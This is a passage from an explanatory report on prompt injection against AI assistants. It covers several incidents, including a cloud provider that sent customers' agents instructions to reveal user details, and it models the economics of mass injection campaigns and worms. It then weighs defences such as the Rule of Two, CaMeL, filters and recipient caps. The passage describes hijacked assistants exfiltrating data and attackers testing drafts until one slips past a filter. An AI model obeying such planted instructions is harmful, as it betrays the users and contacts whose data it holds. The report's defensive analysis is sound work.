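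The Shai-Hulud worm achieved more without hijacking any AI assistant. It appeared on npm in September 2025, stole developers' credentials and used them to add itself to other packages those developers maintained. The first wave affected more than 500 packages. A second wave, in November, published stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub projects. The worm searched for secrets with TruffleHog, a free scanner that companies run on their own code.

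| | Nx | Cline | Shai-Hulud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | February 2026 | September and November 2025 |
| How it reached people | Altered packages | One altered package | Packages that infected other packages |
| What AI tools did | Searched some victims' files | Probably exposed the publishing credential | Nothing |
| Known extent | 2,180 GitHub accounts | About 4,000 downloads | Over 500 packages in the first wave |
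| What the attackers took | 2,349 working credentials | Cline's publishing credential | Developers' credentials |

Access tokens and private keys have recognisable formats, so a conventional scanner can easily find them. An assistant's ability to understand what it reads should matter more when the valuable material is an embarrassing email or details of an unannounced merger. No confirmed criminal case yet involves a hijacked assistant searching for such material.

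### A large company's planted instructions

The newest case involves a cloud provider rather than criminals. On 2 December 2026, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its service had sent instructions to customers' AI agents (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). A developer had been managing a cloud account through Alibaba's official command-line tool, and some requests returned long instructions instead of an ordinary answer. The instructions were for the agent to provide the user's login name and email address, the computer's IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and instructions.

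Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as a security measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending them. The developer's agent did not supply any data, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. The company has not said whether it received any.

The case matters here because the instructions came from the provider's real servers, in reply to a request the user had chosen to make, so neither a spam filter nor a search of web pages would have caught them. In the developer's tests, they appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifier. Someone who broke into a widely used service could reach many agents in the same way. But a single developer noticed the odd replies and posted them on a forum, and within days the company had to explain itself.

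### Why no mass campaign is publicly known

Perhaps too few people have had assistants worth attacking. Google points out that, in the past, AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably even after an attacker had misled them. They probably still can't reliably make payments for an attacker, since few people let an assistant spend freely.

This argument is less convincing for data theft. Suppose preparation costs $10,000, each message costs one cent, 2 percent of messages succeed, and each victim's passwords sell for $10. The attacker would break even after messaging about 53,000 people whose AI assistants read their email. Microsoft's Copilot alone probably had that many such users before Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability.

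Better defences explain why crude attempts fail. Commercial models rarely followed the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues had collected, and GPT-6 Astra resists most of the stronger attacks that OpenAI has tried on it. But models were much easier to fool in 2025, and no mass campaign came to light then either. Assistants have since become harder to fool but have also gained access to more data, and these changes may have offset each other. Researchers' continued success, most recently with ReLeak, suggests that a skilled and patient attacker could still have found a way in.

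The best-supported explanation is that criminals have cheaper ways to make money. Proofpoint suggests that attackers have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well, though it calls this speculation. Sophos' *AI in the underground* finds that only a limited number of criminals use generative AI even to deceive people, although offers to hire AI specialists have increased since January 2026.

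Attackers who use AI can run it themselves. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one operator's agents broke into 27 organisations. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), another attacker-run agent tried to steal cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity in December and was blocked, but related attacks succeeded at two other companies.

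If this explanation is right, defenders cannot rely on the lack of a mass campaign to last. One could begin if, for example, a $150-a-month subscription started to include messages that reliably work.

Campaigns may also have happened without anyone noticing. A hijacked assistant uses its normal permissions, so the theft can look like ordinary work. A victim whose password later turns up for sale would be more likely to blame a phishing email or an infected computer than the assistant.

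Larger campaigns are harder to keep secret. If each victim independently has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering the theft and making it public, a campaign with 100 victims has a 90 percent chance of staying secret. With 1,000 victims the chance is 37 percent, and with 10,000 it is about one in 22,000. The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence against a very large campaign but almost no evidence against small ones.

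Victims may not detect thefts independently, however. If they all use the same assistant and it keeps no record that users can check, they may all miss the theft for the same reason. Only the vendor could then see the theft, and it might fix the flaw without telling anyone. But large thefts are hard to keep quiet once the attacker tries to profit from them, because extortion requires telling the victim and selling data requires showing samples. Spies don't need to do either, so their campaigns could stay hidden much longer than criminal ones of the same size.

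## Estimating the scale of a single campaign

A company that runs an email assistant might want to know how many of its customers one planted message could hit, and whether the attacker would make a profit. Nobody has a confirmed mass campaign to measure, so a defender has to multiply separate estimates:

net income = messages sent × share delivered × share read by an exposed assistant × success rate × share of victims with something of value × money kept per victim − fixed cost − delivery cost.

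An exposed assistant is one that can open private data and send information out. Researchers have directly measured only one of these factors, the success rate, and only in tests.

| Factor | Value in the example | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000,000 | Assumed | The attacker's choice |
| Share delivered | 50% | Assumed | None |
| Share of those read by an exposed assistant | 5% | Inferred | Sales figures and surveys |
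| Success rate | 0.5% or 8.5% | Measured in tests | Gray Swan competition |
| Share of victims with something of value | 50% | Assumed | None for individuals |
| Money kept per victim with something of value | $10 | Inferred | Typical price of one computer's stolen passwords |
| Fixed cost | $10,000 | Assumed | Running example |
| Delivery cost | $0.01 per message | Assumed | Running example |

Of the million messages, 500,000 arrive and 25,000 reach an exposed assistant. The attacker hijacks 125 assistants at a success rate of 0.5 percent and 2,125 at 8.5 percent.

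The campaign costs $20,000, so each hijacked assistant costs $160 at the lower rate and $9.41 at the higher one. In the running example, each hijacked assistant cost $2 because the message worked on 1 percent of all recipients. Here it works on 0.01 to 0.2 percent, since most messages never reach an assistant that could do any harm.

The attacker loses money in both cases. Half of the victims bring in $10 each, for a total of $625 at the lower rate and $10,625 at the higher one. Each additional message costs one cent. At the lower rate, it brings in 0.06 cents, so a bigger campaign loses more. At the higher rate, it brings in 1.06 cents, and the attacker would need to send 16 million messages to recover the cost of preparation.

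### Using competition rates for one finished message

The rates of 0.5 and 8.5 percent include drafts that no criminal would send, so they could be too low for a finished message. Dziemian and colleagues found success rates of 2.5 to 53 percent for reused attacks. At those rates, the mailing would hijack between 625 and 13,250 assistants.

The competition rates could also be too high, because each participant could read the target conversation, while a mass mailer has to write one message for 25,000 conversations they have never seen.

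The rates also average over different kinds of work. An email assistant calls tools, and in the tool-use scenarios attacks succeeded 0.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 8.9 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hardly changes the estimate. But when Gemini operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 16.2 percent of the time, which would mean about 4,050 hijacked assistants.

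Models have also changed since then. At the 0.21 percent attack success rate that GPT-6 Astra showed in OpenAI's own tests, the same mailing would hijack about 53 assistants. Plausible estimates therefore range from about 53 victims to 13,250, a factor of about 250.

Better measurements may come soon. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition several times through August 2026 and is running a three-week contest against production agent harnesses, the software around the model in real products.

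### Comparison with spam

The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam made one sale per 12.4 million emails, or 0.08 per million. The estimate of 125 to 2,125 hijacked assistants per million is roughly 1,600 to 26,000 times as high.

Nearly all of this gap comes from the stages before the attack itself. About one in 33,000 spam emails brought a visitor to the pharmacy, while the example assumes that one message in 40 reaches an exposed assistant. The rates after that stage are much closer, since about 0.27 percent of the pharmacy's visitors tried to buy something and the lower success rate for assistants is 0.5 percent. Most of the estimated advantage over spam therefore depends on the assumptions about delivery and exposure.

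A sale and a hijacked assistant also bring in different amounts of money. Each attempted purchase was worth about $98 to the spammer. A hijacked assistant earns the attacker money only if they can profit from what it found, and in the example it brings in $5 on average. At the lower success rate, the attacker therefore earns about 80 times as much per million messages as the spam campaign did, although the attack succeeds 1,600 times as often. For the victim, a hijacked assistant is worse than a spam purchase because it may expose private files even if the attacker earns nothing.

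Storm's other campaigns are a closer match, because they tried to get people to run a program that would have given the attacker access to their computers. They succeeded about four to six times per million emails. The lower estimate for assistants is 22 to 33 times that rate.

### How many people have an exposed assistant?

No published figure gives the share of people whose assistant can both read their email or documents and send data out. The most reliable number available is the count of paid seats (licences for one user each) for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can search its user's email and documents, so each seat represents an assistant with access to private data.

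*Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reported 15 million Copilot seats in January, about 3.3 percent of paid Microsoft 365 business seats. Directions on Microsoft (2026) puts the number at 20 million a quarter later, and Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had passed 30 million. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reported that total Microsoft 365 seats had reached 470 million by October, so 30 million Copilot seats would be 6.4 percent.

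The current share is probably higher. Microsoft gave no new user total in October, but *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that daily Copilot users rose by nearly 50 percent in a quarter. If seats had grown as fast, there would be about 45 million, a share of 9.6 percent.

A paid seat does not necessarily mean an exposed assistant, because some employees never use theirs and Microsoft has closed the outbound channels that EchoLeak and ReLeak relied on. But Microsoft is also giving Copilot more to do. In June it released Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks using the customer's work data, and it has introduced agents that run continuously.

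Surveys cover more products but give less detail about what those products can access. Fyxer asked directly about reading email for *The AI Productivity Trap* (2026), though it sells an email assistant. The respondents were US office workers, according to TechInformed. A Gallup survey, reproduced by the data graphics site Voronoi, covers which AI tools workers use. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has the best sample, 1,106 employed adults whom the polling company Ipsos recruited by postal address. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) covers executives and knowledge workers, and all of the knowledge workers had used AI in the previous three months.

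| Source | Group | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redmond and Microsoft | Paid Microsoft 365 business seats | Paid Copilot seats | 6.4% |
| Voronoi | US workers in Gallup's survey | Use of AI tools to manage email or communication | 9% |
| Fyxer | US office workers | Use of AI to read email | 22% |
| Epoch AI | US workers who read work documents | Use of AI to read them | 39% |
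| Okta | Knowledge workers who use AI | Use of AI agents | 68% |

Many of the people in these surveys may paste text into a chatbot that has no access to the rest of their files. In Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*, 76 percent of workers said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or the context of their work. If the other 24 percent had such access, and the same share held among people in Fyxer's survey who use AI to read email, about 5 percent of office workers would have an assistant that reads their email and has wider access. But the two surveys covered different people, and those who use AI for email are probably more likely than others to have connected it to their accounts.

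Sending is the hardest part to estimate. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* examined apps connected through OAuth, the system that lets a user give one program access to an account in another. In 20 organisations, it found 4,335 permissions that gave an app full access to a Gmail account, which lets the app read and send mail. But Material Security counted permissions rather than people, and included apps unrelated to AI.

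A reasonable range for the share of office workers in late 2026 whose AI assistant can both read email and send data out is therefore 3 to 22 percent. The low end counts only Copilot seats and assumes that about half of them have a usable outbound channel. The high end uses Fyxer's figure for assistants that read email and assumes that all of them can also send data out.

The assistant must then read the message. Fyxer's product processes an average of 63 emails per user per day. An assistant that sorts all incoming mail reads every message, but one that only answers questions may retrieve just a few. If 10 to 100 percent of the exposed assistants read the planted message, the factor in the formula is between 0.3 and 22 percent.

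The example's 5 percent falls inside that range but is generous to the attacker. Copilot is on 6.4 percent of seats, so to reach 5 percent, nearly four in five of those assistants would have to read the message and have an open outbound channel.

Individual firms can also differ widely from these averages. Microsoft reported that the accounting firm EY had deployed a suite including Copilot to 400,000 employees. Since Copilot covers only a small share of seats overall, many other firms must have little or none of it. The number of exposed assistants reached by the same mailing could therefore range from almost none at one company to thousands at another.

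One exposed employee can be enough to compromise a firm. If 1 percent of employees have an exposed assistant, and these employees are spread at random across firms, a company with 100 staff has a 63 percent chance of having at least one. In Okta's survey, 92 percent of executives said their organisations made moderate or widespread use of agents. Many firms could not replace the 1 percent assumption with a better figure of their own. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 21.1 percent of organisations could not account for agents that employees might be using without approval.

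### Varying one factor at a time

If the success rate is 2 percent, roughly the geometric mean of 0.5 and 8.5 percent, the mailing hijacks 500 assistants and brings in $2,500 before costs. The table compares the factors by changing one at a time from this baseline.

| Factor | Low value | High value | Income at low value | Income at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0.007% | 100% | $0.35 | $5,000 |
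| Read by an exposed assistant | 0.3% | 22% | $150 | $11,000 |
| Success rate | 0.21% | 53% | $263 | $66,250 |
| Something of value | 10% | 100% | $500 | $5,000 |
| Money kept | $1 | $439 | $250 | $109,750 |

The delivery rate has by far the widest range, and nearly all of it is below the 50 percent used in the example. The low value is the share of Storm's pharmacy emails that reached Gmail inboxes in 2008. At that rate, only 70 of the million messages would arrive. A planted message that resembles ordinary business mail might get through much more often, but nobody seems to have published a delivery rate for such messages. A spam filter could still stop a campaign that would otherwise be large.

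The money kept per victim has the largest effect on the upside. A dollar from half of the victims averages 50 cents per victim, about what WannaCry earned per infected computer. The high value, $439, is the average price brokers asked in early 2026 for access to one hacked organisation. An attacker would struggle to earn that from every victim, because several might work for the same company and the attacker could sell access to it only once.

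To break even, the attacker needs $20,000, eight times the income in the middle case. A success rate of 16 percent would be enough on its own, and so would $80 from each victim with something of value. None of the other three factors could raise income that far alone, even at its highest value. If sending cost $80 per million emails, as it did in 2008, the attacker would need only $10,080, and exposure of just over 20 percent would also be enough. But filters probably stop the cheapest mail most often, so an attacker may not get both low prices and good delivery.

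The share of victims with something of value is largely guesswork. Material Security's *Workspace Risk Index* (2026) analysed 159 organisations in August and found sensitive emails in all 158 whose email the company could monitor. About 46 million emails contained usernames and passwords, an average of nearly 300,000 per organisation. That suggests a share of 50 percent may be too low for business mailboxes. But the company, which sells protection for such accounts, did not report how many mailboxes held these emails or how many of the passwords still worked.

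If hijacked assistants also forwarded the message, a reproduction number of 0.5 would double the number of victims in every row.

### When the average is misleading

If each assistant failed independently, the number hijacked in a campaign would be fairly predictable. With an average of 125, about 95 percent of campaigns would hijack between 103 and 147 assistants. With an average of 2,125, the range would be 2,039 to 2,211.

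But assistants that share a model tend to fail on the same messages. Suppose instead that a message works on half of the exposed assistants or on none.

| Average success rate | Average number hijacked | Campaigns that hijack nobody | Campaigns that hijack about 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 125 | 99 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 8.5% | 2,125 | 83 in 100 | 17 in 100 |

The averages are the same as before, but no campaign's result is close to them. This invented case implies a correlation of about 0.5 between assistants, which matches the rough estimate from the Gray Swan study but is probably too high for real users.

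Correlation also affects whether the attack is profitable. With 12,500 hijacked assistants, the attacker takes in $62,500, of which $42,500 is profit. An attacker who tests messages first can avoid sending most of the useless ones, so a defender should plan for the campaign with 12,500 victims as well as for the average.

The exposed assistants would also have to share the weakness. If the message worked on only one product, and that product made up 40 percent of the exposed assistants, the number of victims would fall from 12,500 to 5,000.

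### How fast the vendor responds

A vendor can stop a campaign partway through. Suppose the attacker sends all million messages at once, and exposed assistants read them after an average of seven days, because many users ask about the relevant subject only later. If the chance of reading a waiting message stays the same from day to day, the share already read after t days is

1 − e^(−t/7).

| Vendor's fix arrives after | Share already read | Hijacked at a rate of 8.5% | Hijacked if the message works on half |
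|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3.5% | 75 | 440 |
| 1 day | 13% | 280 | 1,660 |
| 1 week | 63% | 1,340 | 7,900 |
| 4 weeks | 98% | 2,090 | 12,300 |

If each hijacked assistant brings in $5 on average, the attacker needs to hijack 4,000 of them to recover the $20,000. A message that works on half of the exposed assistants reaches that number after about 2.7 days. A fix within a day would leave the attacker about $11,700 short, while a fix after a week would allow a profit of about $19,500.

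A fix that took as long as EchoLeak's, at least four months, would not have limited this campaign. The delay also includes the time it takes someone to notice the attack. Microsoft told investors that its Purview software had audited more than 50 billion Copilot interactions for compliance, so records of a theft might well exist, but someone would still have to find the theft among those records.

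Agents that run continuously could make even a quick fix too slow. If assistants read messages as they arrive, the main limit on a campaign is how fast the attacker can send them. An attacker sending 50,000 messages an hour would have sent 300,000 before a fix arrived after six hours. A message that worked on half of the exposed assistants would have hijacked 3,750 of them, instead of the 440 in the table. The attacker would have spent $13,000 and taken in $18,750.

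## What defenders should do first

The attacker's income is the product of several factors, so a defence that brings any one of them to zero stops the whole campaign. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 on a campaign and takes in $62,500 because the message works on half of the 25,000 exposed assistants that read it. If the vendor halves the success rate, the attacker still makes a profit of $11,250, whereas closing every outbound channel makes the attacker lose the full $20,000.

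Defences also inconvenience users, who may lose features, see tasks fail or spend time answering questions. A vendor could stop every attack by withdrawing the assistant, but users would then lose all the useful work it does. Defenders should therefore start with measures that remove most of the attacker's income while preventing little useful work.

| Defence | What it reduces | What users lose |
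|---|---|---|
| Removing one of the three abilities | Share of assistants that are exposed | Tasks that need all three |
| Planning before reading untrusted text | Success rate | Tasks whose steps depend on that text |
| Training and filters | Success rate and delivery | Little, apart from false alarms |
| Asking the user | Success rate | Time and attention |
| Capping outgoing messages | Reproduction number | Large automated mailings |
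| Fast central repairs | Number of assistants the attack reaches in time | A feature, for a while |
| Pressure on payment services | Money the attacker keeps | Speed of some honest payments |

### Removing one of the three abilities

Willison advises people who connect tools to an assistant never to combine access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly recommends that developers give an agent no more than two of three properties within one session. These properties closely match Willison's three, except that the third also covers changing things, such as deleting files or making payments.

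A new session starts with an empty context, so nothing the agent read earlier can influence it. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which would normally have all three properties. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, so that a stranger's instructions never reach the model. Blocking its access to private data would leave nothing to steal, but would also make it nearly useless. The developer could also require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient before the assistant sends it.

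Restricting whom the assistant can email probably inconveniences users the least, since it can still read everything and draft any reply. Restricting whose email it can read would exclude new customers and other welcome strangers. It would also fail to stop a worm, which arrives from a colleague's real account.

An agent can also swap one property for another during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first uses the internet without access to private data, then permanently switches off outside communication before it opens internal systems. Even if it has picked up planted instructions, it can't send anything out.

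Software outside the model can enforce these limits, so an attacker can't get around them by rewording a message. Instructing the model to observe them is much weaker protection. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that guidance from the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud division treats such instructions as mere suggestions. The guidance recommends "default-deny", which means blocking every action that nobody has expressly allowed.

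The Rule of Two has gaps. Developers can overlook an outbound channel, and researchers found three new ways to steal data from Copilot after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings without thinking, and that the rule is hard to apply to agents that work in the background. Some attacks also need only two of the properties. A worm can spread through any assistant that reads strangers' messages and sends its own, even one with no access to private data.

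Users who combine tools from different makers can break the rule without noticing. Meta suggests labeling each tool with the properties it gives an agent, so that software could block a risky combination or ask for approval.

Some vendors restrict the outbound channel only where private data might leave through it. OpenAI's Safe Url check looks for information from a conversation that is about to go to a third party. It either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it and tells the agent to try another way. In Google's Chrome browser, the agent can open a model-written web address only if the address is already public, because one the model made up could contain private data (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Such checks limit users far less than removing the assistant's web access would.

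### Planning before reading

Some useful tasks need all three abilities. CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design, lets an assistant read strangers' text without letting that text add to its actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

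1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, finds an address in it and sends a reminder to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. The planning model never sees the email.
3. When the program needs the address, a second model reads the email and returns one. This model has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
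4. The software attaches tags to the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these tags, known as capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the software checks the tags against a policy. If the address came from an untrusted email and isn't one the user already trusts, the software can ask the user.

A planted instruction can't add a step, such as a search for bank statements, because the planning model has already finished the program. It could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which is why CaMeL needs the policy check. Willison's earlier design had the two models but no tags, so it would not have detected the change.

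CaMeL can't do some tasks. If a user asks it to do whatever an email requests, the planning model can't write the program, because the steps are in text it must not read. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of trials without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. In a separate test without attacks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

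Strong models may also gain less from CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it. But those attacks came from an existing benchmark, and participants in the Gray Swan competition successfully attacked every model they tested. CaMeL can block a step that an attack adds even when the model fails to recognise the attack, so its protection should hold up better against new attacks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the checks on halved CaMeL's success at ordinary banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares a rival design, also called SecureClaw, with an adapted version of CaMeL. The adapted CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Users must therefore choose whether to run CaMeL without the checks, and risk missing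 a changed address, or with them, and have it fail at many more tasks.

Researchers are working on both problems. Garby and colleagues built an agent that, with its checks on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and a computer has checked the team's proof that its method of tracking data is sound.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that in every attack that got past CaMeL, one agent had passed a stranger's text to another as part of an instruction, and the receiving agent had treated it as trusted. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. It stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Protecting each agent separately may therefore not be enough to protect an organisation's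 whole system.

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model has to foresee everything that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a version that kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still influence which of the planned actions the agent chose.

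Chrome has a looser version of the idea. The main model reads web pages and proposes each action, and a second model decides whether that action serves the user's request. The second model sees a description of the action but not the page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Parker also describes limits on which sites an agent may use during a task. This design lacks CaMeL's guarantee, but the agent can change its plan in response to what it finds.

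An attack success rate of zero means little unless buyers also know how many tasks the agent still completes. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that a filter restricting an agent's tools stopped every attack in a banking test but cut task completion from 86.6 percent to 25 percent. With another defence, the attack success rate fell from 4.3 percent to 0.5 percent, and the agent still completed 79.7 percent of tasks. Most users would probably prefer the second defence.

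### Training and filters

Training a model to resist planted instructions takes no effort from users. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker the company uses to improve its browser agent. In one test, the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

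OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and thinks it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), testers defeated most of the published defences they tried by adapting their attacks to each one. Newer models have improved, and GPT-6 Astra resists far more of OpenAI's test attacks than its predecessor did, but defenders still have to train models against attacks that nobody has written yet.

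Defences can also look more practical in simple tests than they are. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed about 80 percent of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark but 53.4 percent in *AgentDyn* (2026), where agents have to adapt as a task develops.

Filters are meant to detect planted instructions before the model acts on them. Willison says sellers boast of catching 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. OpenAI says filters usually miss fully developed attacks because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

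A filter's 95 percent block rate is especially misleading for mass attacks. An attacker who can test drafts against the filter should need about 20 to find one that gets through, and then a million copies of that draft may get through as well.

False alarms are another problem because planted instructions are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one web page in 124,000. A filter that caught 95 percent of those pages and wrongly flagged one ordinary page in 1,000 would give about 130 false warnings for each correct one, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

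Reducing the attacker's success rate is still worthwhile, because it cuts profit by a larger percentage than income. In the example at the start of this section, halving the success rate halves income but cuts profit by almost three-quarters.

The effect on a worm can be even larger, because a vendor may be able to stop an epidemic without stopping every attack. In case B of the invented worm example, the attack kept doubling. If the success rate were 4 percent instead of 10, the reproduction number would be 0.8 and the attack would die out after about 5,000 victims.

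Both calculations depend on how often the attacker's best message works, which may not fall when a vendor's reported average does.

### Asking the user

Many defences leave a decision to the user when software can't make it. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time that advisers tend not to count, but the advice helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

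The same applies to assistants that ask for permission. Suppose each of Copilot's 30 million paid users spent five seconds on each of ten permission requests a day. If their time is worth $15 an hour, the requests would cost about $6.25 million a day. The campaign in the example earned the attacker $62,500. Even if the victims lost 100 times that amount, their losses would only equal the cost of one day of requests.

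People who answer many permission requests stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, which describes Anthropic's results, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic now uses such a classifier by default on several of its plans, so it has an interest in the classifier doing well. As with a filter, an attacker might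 also find a command that the classifier always allows.

Confirmation requests may be more useful for detecting an attack than for stopping it, because people's mistakes vary more than AI assistants' do. If 12,500 hijacked assistants each asked for permission and 13.6 percent of users refused, 1,700 people would have noticed something odd. If one in 100 of them reported it, the vendor would receive 17 reports about the same message.

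Requests for approval should be rare enough for people to read. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reports that Chrome's agent stops before it finalises a contract, makes a payment or sends a mass email. People may also pay more attention to a request that summarises the whole job. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's coding assistant rejected 39 percent of its plans, though many may have wanted something different.

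### Measures only platforms can take

A vendor can limit how many new people an assistant writes to without its user's approval. In case B, each hijacked assistant reached 100 contacts. A cap of 40 would reduce the reproduction number from 2 to 0.8, the same effect as cutting the success rate from 10 to 4 percent. Few people would notice such a cap, and those who send newsletters could approve those mailings in advance.

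A daily cap on new recipients has to account for how long an assistant stays hijacked. With a cap of ten a day, a hijacked assistant can reach 40 new recipients in four days and 100 in ten. A cap also does little against data theft, because one message can be enough to carry a password. To prevent theft, the vendor has to restrict where the assistant can send data.

Researchers have paid less attention to limits on an agent's actions than to the model itself. A table in *Agentic AI Security* (2025) lists five designs that resist prompt injection. None of them restricts how often an agent can act, keeps records for investigators or offers a way to undo damage, so the company that runs the agent has to add these protections.

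Fixes that a vendor makes centrally also protect users who do nothing. In the earlier example, a fix after six hours left about 440 hijacked assistants, compared with 7,900 after a week. Chrome can deliver fixes through automatic updates. A vendor can also switch off a vulnerable feature before a newly trained model is ready.

Stopping the agent may not be enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that an access token may keep working afterward, so defenders have to cancel it separately. They also have to change any passwords the attacker has already received.

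Vendors and email providers could also share what they detect. When one company finds a planted message, the others could remove copies from inboxes before assistants read them. In the earlier example, 87 percent of the exposed assistants had not yet read the message after one day. Removing copies would also protect assistants that no vendor can repair centrally because people run them on their own computers.

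A mass attack gives defenders many chances to see the same method, although attackers could respond by varying the wording of each copy. Companies would also have to share information without exposing their customers' mail. Chrome's automated tests prioritize places where one attack could reach many people, such as advertisements and comments on social media.

Payment companies could reduce what attackers keep by delaying unusual payments made by AI assistants and closing the accounts that receive them. Spam shows why this can work, since a few banks handled the payments for most spam sales. These measures would do little against thieves who take cryptocurrency and nothing against spies.

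### Who bears the loss

Companies may not take these measures if other people pay for the damage. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued that systems often fail because those who could protect them don't bear the cost of failure. When customers disputed cash-machine withdrawals, American banks had to refund them unless the bank could show that the customer was wrong, while British customers had to prove their case. So British banks had less reason to be careful, and fraud grew.

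Attacks on assistants could create the same problem. The vendor controls the model's training, most outbound channels and the speed of repairs, but the user loses the data. The attack can also harm the user's contacts. At a reproduction number of 0.5, half of all victims receive the attack from another victim's assistant, and an organisation that considers only its own losses would ignore that harm.

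Liability was still unsettled in late 2026. In October, the lawyer Hengesbaugh treated it as an open question that organisations should consider carefully (*Thought for the week*). Companies that sell agents tended to place responsibility on their customers. OpenAI's guide states that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". Mick McNeil, head of the software company Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

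McNeil is right about the technology, but that doesn't mean customers should bear every loss. A vendor that can't prevent every attack can still close outbound channels and respond quickly, and it will do more of both if failures cost it money. But customers who never bore a loss would have little reason to limit what their assistants can access.

OpenAI divides security work according to who controls each part of the system. A provider that runs the agent platform secures the service and protects any credentials it stores. The customer decides who may use the agent, which data it can reach and when it needs approval. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who pays for the losses in a typical mass attack, where the customer has given an email assistant access to email, as the vendor intended, and the vendor's model then follows a stranger's instructions.

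Official guidance was also incomplete. The US standards agency NIST had started an initiative on standards for AI agents and published guidance on agents that go wrong. On 3 December, Parnes (2026) criticised the guidance for leaving victims exposed, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* NIST can recommend good practice, but courts and legislators would have to decide who compensates victims.

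### Priorities for vendors, organisations and individuals

Vendors can protect the most people at once, so their choices matter most.

| Rank | What vendors should do | Reason for the rank | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop private data from going to places the user hasn't approved | Prevents theft whatever the message says, and interferes with few tasks | Researchers keep finding channels that vendors missed |
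| 2 | Keep records and be ready to switch off a feature within hours | Limits even attacks that nobody foresaw | Assistants that read mail on arrival may leave too little time |
| 3 | Cap messages to new recipients | Can stop a worm, and few users would notice | Does little against theft |
| 4 | Train models on new attacks | Lowers the success rate at little cost to users | Deserves a higher rank if gains like GPT-6 Astra's continue |
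| 5 | Make the assistant plan before it reads untrusted text | Blocks added steps, but too many ordinary tasks still fail | Strong models lose fewer tasks, so waiting may be a mistake |

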